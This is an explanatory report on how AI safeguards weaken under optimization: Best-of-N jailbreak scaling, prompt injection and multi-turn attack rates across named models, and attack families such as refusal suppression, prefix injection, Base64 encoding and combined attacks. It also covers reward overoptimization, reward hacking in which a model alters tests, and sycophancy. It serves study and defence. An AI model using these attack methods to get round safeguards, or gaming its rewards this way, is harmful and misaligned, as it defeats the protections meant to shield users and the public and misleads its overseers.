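# AI safety measures that degraded once training or users optimized against them

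## What it means for a safeguard to degrade under optimization

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing a given harm. Developers train chatbots to decline requests for help with weapons, run filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and monitor how people use their systems. Many of these measures do well in tests before release but worse afterwards, once people have spent time looking for ways around them or further training has weakened them. The common cause is optimization pressure, meaning repeated search or training that keeps whatever scores better on some goal, such as getting an answer or earning a reward. A criminal applies it by rewording a forbidden question until the model answers, and a company can apply it without malice by training its model to please customers.

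### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of weights in a large model by adjusting them slightly whenever the model's output misses the target.

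Pretraining is usually the largest stage of training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, during which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

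Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Refusal training uses the same method to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, until it usually declines such requests.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it an answer to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update its weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings may come from people or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. In both cases, the rating is a proxy reward, a measurable score that training raises and that stands in for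 what the developer wants. For example, a thumbs-up from a user is a proxy for having helped that user, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to flattery.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, improves results on hard problems, and observers can read it.

### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, through refusal training or through adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. These safeguards are copied along with the model. But the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so later training that changes those weights can change the refusals too.

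Other safeguards are outside the model. A product such as ChatGPT combines several models with other software, which can include filters that check inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A filter can stop an answer that the model would have given, and its developer can replace it without changing the model. It protects only the copies of the model that run with the filter in place.

Monitoring catches misuse and misbehavior during or after use. Staff or automated systems search conversations for signs of abuse and close accounts. Other monitors check a model's chain of thought or internal computations for signs of deception. The value of these monitors depends on monitorability, which is how well observers can detect a model's misbehavior from what they can see. A monitor that checks only the chain of thought can easily catch a model that reasons openly about breaking a rule,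 but it can't detect the violation if the model writes nothing about it.

Developers often stack these layers. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic listed filters, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as cybersecurity protections for its Claude Fable 5 model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) depicts such stacks as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Accidental failures get through these gaps by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

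### Who or what applies the pressure

Optimization pressure on a safeguard comes from users, from people who change the weights, and from the developer's own training. These sources differ in what they can alter and in how much information each attempt provides.

A user can change the wording, language, claimed purpose and order of requests, but not the model's weights or filters. The user learns from each reply, which may be a refusal, a hedged partial answer or what the user asked for. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them. Repeated attacks do not always produce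 a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's testers ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that processes it for the user may follow them. The attacker gets poorer feedback here because they may never see the model's reply. They have to judge success by whether the action they wanted happens, or practice beforehand on their own account.

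Researchers report results of both kinds as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or target requests on which an attack gets past the safeguard. These two shares can differ greatly because an attacker may try the same request more than once. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. A year later, rates varied widely between models. On a tracker that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows how a safeguard works and adjusts the attack to it, whereas a test that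 uses a fixed list of old attacks may mostly measure whether the developer has seen the list.

People who change the weights have far more control and feedback. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Whoever holds a copy can leave out the filters and monitoring, then fine-tune the refusals away. They can inspect every parameter, compute which weight changes would make a refusal less likely, and test the result as often as they like, without a company monitoring them or closing their account. Bengio and colleagues stress in the 2026 report that a release is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too. Those customers choose the training examples and can use the changed model, but the company keeps the weights and can screen what they submit.

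The developer's own training can change any of the model's weights, and every response the developer rates provides feedback. This training can weaken a safeguard even if nobody intends it to. If responses that get past the safeguard earn slightly more reward on average, training makes them more common, which is an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI believes this is roughly how one update made its GPT-4o model too eager to please. In its account, several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

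A related failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the task was for. For example, a model that should repair a program might alter the tests instead. iAfrica also reports Gray Swan's figures for reward hacking, which are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bengio and colleagues warn that a monitor can also become unreliable if a developer trains a system on the monitor's scores.

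### What counts as degradation

In this report, a safeguard degrades when its measured performance drops once training or users optimize against it. The comparison is valid only if the safeguard and the performance measure both stay the same.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has built a test on this logic. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* sets out the steps. Testers measure how a system does on an established safety benchmark, apply a standard suite of jailbreaks to the same system, and subtract:

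Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

A system that responded safely 95% of the time at baseline and 70% under attack would have a gap of 25 percentage points. The same evaluators grade both rounds so that stricter grading is not mistaken for a stronger attack. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than at baseline. The gap probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because the suite uses widely known jailbreaks that were not tailored to the system being tested.

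The word "degrade" covers two different events. Retraining changes the safeguard itself by altering the weights that produced refusals. Finding a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged but lowers its safety score, because the earlier score held only for the kinds of input that testers had tried.

A jailbreak can therefore look much like the result of weak testing. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether ordinary use would have exposed the failure. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Suppose a developer tests refusals only in English, and a Swahili speaker, asking in her own language, gets an answer that the model should have withheld. The safeguard has not degraded, because it was always weak in Swahili and the English tests never covered that weakness. Somebody who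 tries one language after another until the model complies is optimizing against the safeguard, even though the flaw is the same. Cisco (2026) similarly criticizes several widely used safety benchmarks for testing single prompts and leaving out longer exchanges.

Safety behavior can also degrade when nobody is optimizing against it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. The person in that example is in distress and isn't testing different prompts to get around the safeguard, which fails because the conversation is long. Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long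 conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. There is some reason to expect this kind of fix to last, since people in distress do not change tactics in response to it.

An old failure can also become more harmful without becoming more frequent. Jailbreaking a basic chatbot yields forbidden text. Kumari points out in *Explained* that the same trick can lead to stolen data when the model has access to a company's databases and software. If the attack success rate is 5% in both cases, the safeguard is no less effective than before.

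A jailbreak's rating can fall even when the model's behavior stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, that output would have helped attackers a great deal. Today the same output rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a scheme the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released for comment in November 2026 scores severity and likelihood separately. This helps distinguish this kind of change from a real drop in protection.

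### Hazards that respond to protection

Much of safety engineering deals with hazards that do not respond to protection. Fitting a seat belt does not change the physics of a car crash or make collisions more likely to come from the angle the belt covers worst, so last year's crash test is still good evidence. People who attack a safeguard, however, respond to it by shifting their attacks to whatever it leaves uncovered.

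Engineers have long distinguished *safety*, which is protection from unintended harm, from *security*, which is protection from deliberate attack (*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, 2025). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical difference between the two. Accidental failures stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so engineers can estimate their frequency from a large enough record. Attackers keep changing their methods, which makes the record a poor guide. An attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million times. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case instead of estimating a probability as safety engineers would.

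Qi and colleagues also warn against dismissing a safeguard just because attackers can defeat it. Safety training and filters reduce accidental harm even where they fail against deliberate attacks, and most users are not attackers.

The developer's own training fits awkwardly into this division. Nobody involved intends harm, as in the accidents that safety engineers study, but training changes the probabilities those engineers rely on. If a rare response that gets past the safeguard happens to earn a high reward, the next update makes it slightly more common, and training then has more such responses to reward.

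## How repeated search finds what a safeguard misses

The simplest way to optimize against a safeguard is to try again. Suppose each try gets past it with probability p, and the result of one try has no effect on the next. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Cutting the chance per try to 0.1% helps less than it might seem to, because the attacker can reach the same odds with about ten times as many tries.

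Testers usually report an average over many requests, which can hide large differences between requests. For example, two models might each comply with 1% of harmful requests when each request is tried once. In the first model, every request has a 1% chance of working on each try. In the second, half the requests never work and the other half work 2% of the time. After 500 tries per request, an attacker would have answers to about 99% of the requests from the first model but only about 50% from the second, and more tries would not raise the second figure above 50%.

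Real results fall between these extremes. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every target had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% at ten tries and 99% at 100. The lower measured rate at 100 tries suggests that some targets were much harder to break than average.

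The ranking of defenses can also change under repeated tries when some requests are more likely to get through than others. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one defense that stopped 99.8% of individual tries and another that stopped 95.6%. When an attacker had 100 tries at each of 100 requests, the first defense failed on 12 requests and the second on 10. If failures had been spread evenly across requests, the defenses would have failed on about 18 and 99. The second defense did much better than that because its failures were concentrated on the same few requests.

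An attack that does worse on a single try can also do better over many, so ranking attacks by their single-try scores can mislead developers about which is the greater threat. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One made random changes to the text of a request, and the other used text written by a model trained for the purpose. The random changes did worse on a single try but were ahead by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's text.

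### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Much of this work goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The method makes random superficial changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters or odd capitalization, and sends version after version to the model until one gets a harmful answer. It needs no access to the model's weights and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones. The researchers tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. An automatic grader flagged possible successes, and people checked every flagged answer. The human check matters because a grader that is wrong once in a thousand times would produce many false successes over 10,000 tries.

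Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when the researchers asked once in plain text, 41% when they tried 100 altered versions, and 78% when they tried 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%. The method also worked on images and speech, although image attacks did consistently worse than text attacks on the same model. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers have continued to study how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

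When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful altered text prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They also found no pattern linking particular changes to particular requests. The changes seem to have worked mainly by making the model's responses more varied, which gave rare failures more chances to appear. After 500 tries on GPT-4o, altered requests had succeeded 22 times as often as unaltered requests that were simply repeated. The researchers also raised the odds of each try by adding an existing jailbreak to the random changes, which cut the number of samples needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

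The researchers also found that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell roughly as a power law, so every tenfold increase in samples divided it by about the same factor. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a factor of about two. This quantity is close to the share of requests for which the attack has not yet succeeded, once that share is small. The pattern let the researchers predict the final success rate from the first 1,000 samples, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

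### Why the average rises slowly

The power law is puzzling because the chance that every try has failed on a single request should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the jailbreaking data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed this exponential decline for individual requests. The average across requests falls more slowly because some requests have a tiny chance of success on each try.

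If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the requests, the average share still unbroken after n tries is 1/(n + 1), which is 9% after ten tries and 1% after 100. A single request with p = 50% would have a 0.1% chance of surviving ten tries. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests are broken in the first few tries and mostly hard ones remain. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if enough requests have chances close to zero. This explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had no such group of very hard requests, was an exception in the earlier data, with a success curve that climbed faster than a power law.

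The hard requests also make it difficult to forecast from a small test. A request that failed 100 times may still have a one-in-500 chance of working on each try, but putting the observed rate into the formula treats that chance as zero. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a probability distribution to the whole set of requests, including those that had not yet worked. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the simple method.

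Researchers disagree about what happens as the number of attempts keeps growing. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue that it depends on the requests least likely to succeed. If some of these have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, the attacker's progress follows a power law. If every request has at least some fixed minimum chance, the share that has never succeeded eventually falls exponentially. They saw this faster exponential pattern on smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, when they added strong attack text to the requests.

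*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the switch to exponential growth. In Biroli's model, the power law's exponent rises as tries accumulate, and the apparent switch is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. Fitting five numbers per model on up to 100 altered versions of each request was enough to predict results at 10,000. The experiments covered only open models of at most 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the largest systems behave the same way. If they do, a fixed power law understates the success rate an attacker will reach after many tries. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

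### From repeated tries to a proxy reward

Developers also use repeated search to get better answers. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Some high-scoring answers are good, but the reward model overrates others. As n grows, the program has more of both kinds to choose from.

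Goodhart's law describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a language model, the measure is the proxy reward. The economist Charles Goodhart published an early version of the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and Keith Hoskin gave it roughly its modern wording in 1996.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a proxy reward before the true result gets worse. Because this would have required a very large number of human ratings, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used 100,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train and evaluate smaller proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model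 against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. This let them track both the proxy score, which a developer would see, and the "true" score, which a developer normally can't observe.

To compare light and heavy optimization, they needed a measure of how far the optimized model had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

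KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization. For each answer, the logarithm measures how many times likelier it has become, and the sum averages these logarithms over the answers the optimized model gives. If nothing has changed, the KL is zero. If the model now always gives an answer it used to give one time in 100, the KL is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms.

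For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later showed that this expression is an upper bound, so the actual divergence can be somewhat smaller.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

In both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

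Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly optimization produces gains, and b sets how quickly losses build up. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Take a made-up case of best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25:

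| Samples (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. The true reward peaks at about 148 samples and then declines slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. It takes about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would not see this decline.

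Reinforcement learning with the same two coefficients would peak much later, at a d of about 20, and return to zero at about 55. The coefficients differ between the methods in practice, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve. But Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. A small, well-aimed change to a model can greatly alter its behavior, and a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

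The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models delayed and reduced the decline in true reward. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

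Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length readers prefer. Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error, and the reward and the error vary equally. When an answer is chosen for its high proxy score, half of its advantage then comes from real quality and half from luck, so the true reward rises, though by less than the proxy score.

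### How well the laws have held up

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model stood in for human judgment. People make mistakes when they rate answers, and they may prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this gap between what people rate highly and what they want. It also leaves out models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which might break the trends altogether.

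In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgments of summaries. Performance again rose and then fell, and models allowed to move furthest from their starting point often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

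*Better Call Reward* (2026) adds evidence from a task with real answers. It follows a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning and checks its accuracy on questions it had not trained on. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while true accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45, the KL divergence was still only about 0.007. This small experiment can't establish a general threshold, but it is a good reason not to treat low KL divergence as proof of safety.

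Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, and its effect was like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned runs with a KL constraint stayed close to the starting model, while an alternative without one badly overoptimized a model of 2.8 billion parameters. These findings are compatible, because a penalty that only stops a model before the gold score peaks is still useful to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is.

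Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add something that the original formulas lacked, an explicit role for the amount of preference data. Their analysis implies that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving the model further risks overoptimization without offering more true reward. More data raises this ceiling, but slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%. The researchers tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found a close fit. A plain logarithm of M fitted nearly as well for their smallest proxy, and the gold standard was once again a model rather than people.

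Collecting new ratings during training can also help. If a developer pauses k times at equal distances to collect ratings and build a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning implies a gain of b·d·log k over a single run. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The result seems plausible because each new reward model is trained on the kind of answers that the previous one had begun to score incorrectly.

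### When more search does not help

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites work showing that true quality inevitably improves and then declines for a broad class of best-of-n methods. In general, whether true quality must decline depends on the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme errors are rare enough and independent of true quality, quality can rise without limit as a developer relaxes the KL penalty.

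With heavy-tailed errors, where enormous overestimates are less rare, the same KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose a worthless answer has a proxy score of 10,000 and the starting model gives it once in a million times. Training that raises that to once in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward at a KL of only about 0.006. The model scores far higher on average but behaves as before 99.9% of the time. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the hopeful result for light tails may not apply.

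Repeated attacks succeed only if the safeguard has a gap. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The model was the same in both settings, so the difference must lie in what the attacker could reach. Even 200 straight failures don't prove that an attack can't work, because one with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail 200 times in a row about 13% of the time.

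Developers have also reduced how often repeated attacks succeed. On a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15. Sol's single-attempt rate was therefore higher than Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts.

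Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the prompts or the replies vary. Resending the same prompt to a model that always gives the same reply adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in part of their experiment and reran the whole set with more varied responses.

Each try also takes money or labor, or risks the loss of an account. Random rewording is cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run with 100 samples per request that got past GPT-4o's safeguards on half of the requests. An attacker who needs a person to write every prompt, or who loses an account after a few suspicious messages, can't make anywhere near 10,000 attempts. If account closures limit an attacker to 20 tries with a 0.1% chance each, the formula gives a 2% chance of success, whereas 10,000 tries at the same odds would be almost certain to succeed.

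## Refusal training against users who keep trying

Refusal training tends to leave many gaps that users can find through repeated attempts. Developers use examples to teach a model to refuse, but no set of examples can cover every way of asking for something harmful, so the model has to generalize to requests it has never seen.

For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues ran a small version of this process. They fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models on questions about a harmless topic, each paired with a refusal. When the topic was mathematics, both models then refused about 95% of a set of grade-school problems. The examples didn't state a rule, so the models had to infer what the forbidden questions had in common, and a model trained this way can learn to respond to their wording or format as well as their subject. All eight kinds of jailbreak the researchers tested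 could get past refusals of mathematics.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for these gaps. They call the first competing objectives. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, later training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but the model may comply with a harmful request if an attacker writes the prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text.

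Prefix injection and refusal suppression are two attack families in this group. Refusal suppression got GPT-4 to answer 25% of 32 harmful requests, most of which it refused when asked plainly. Reversing the attack's instructions without changing the rest of the prompt reduced the rate to zero, so the instructions had weakened the refusals, rather than the extra text around the request.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. One example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests in a Base64 attack. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

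Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not close either gap on their own. As models gain abilities, safety training has to cover new kinds of input. Competing objectives come from the training goal itself. In the method behind GPT-4, that goal included a KL penalty, which helps prevent overoptimization but also keeps the model close to how it behaved before it was trained to refuse.

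The researchers tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the best models of the time. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. They then tried their three best attacks on 317 further requests that both models had refused. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

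Combining attacks was especially effective. Against Claude, prefix injection got answers to none of the 32 requests, refusal suppression to five and Base64 to 12. Trying them one after another could therefore have got answers to at most 17 requests, but a single prompt that combined all three got answers to 21. A developer who tests each technique only separately would miss the added effect of combining them.

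Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed on it, including some that worked on GPT-4, but other kinds of attack still worked. The model also refused a harmless request presented in the same way as the role-play attacks, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the format more than the harm.

The two causes are plausible, but Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for them because they couldn't inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood. The two causes are also hard to separate by experiment. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalization, on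 the theory that a mixture of techniques is further from anything in the safety training than each technique alone. But a combined attack can also increase the pressure on the model to comply, so its success could be due to either cause.

### A known jailbreak on a new model

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that developers don't always train models against jailbreaks that are already public. These should be the easiest kind to train against, because the developer has the exact text. In May, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for FAR.AI, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

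V4-Pro refused every request that the testers made directly. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| Authority manipulation | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Response prefill | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

The most successful attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the quickest, because it had already been written as a jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It had circulated on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Either DeepSeek had not trained the new model against it or the training had failed. The same text worked across many requests, so an attacker who had it needed no skill and did not have to search for other attacks.

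In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025).

V4-Pro is a poor guide to other companies' models. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. The V4-Pro test does show that a perfect score on direct requests can be almost useless for predicting resistance to attack.

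### From single prompts to conversations

Most of this evidence comes from single prompts. After a refusal, a user can also reply, give a new reason for asking, or approach the subject in steps. Testers call this a multi-turn attack.

In May 2026 Cisco published a comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. It used five main strategies: role-play, contextual ambiguity, refusal reframing, information decomposition, and crescendo, in which the attacker escalates gradually.

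| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% |
| Claude models (five) | 2–4% | 11–16% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models looked about equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 did clearly worse in conversations. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over all the models, the strategies succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, but for each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

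Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A model that reasons before answering may be more likely to detect that a conversation is leading to a harmful request, but Cisco did not test this explanation.

Conversations succeeded less often than single prompts against the three Amazon Nova models. This is puzzling because an attacker who can send several messages can always open with the prompt that works best by itself. Given the same requests, a competent attacker should do at least as well in a conversation as with a single prompt. But Cisco's two tests used separate collections of prompts. The single prompts that succeeded most often involved hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, and the Nova models may be especially weak on that material. They may also refuse more often after an attacker's first suspicious message, although the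 attacker could get around that by opening a new conversation.

The Nova results therefore suggest that the two tests measure different weaknesses, not that long conversations make a model safer. This also complicates the other results, because GPT-5.4's rise from 3% to 25% may come partly from the change of requests and not only from the attacker's freedom to reply.

Cisco's multi-turn figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. Nova 2 Lite's 8% could therefore mean that attackers succeeded in roughly 8% of conversations, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, or in as many as 38%, if each success came in a different conversation.

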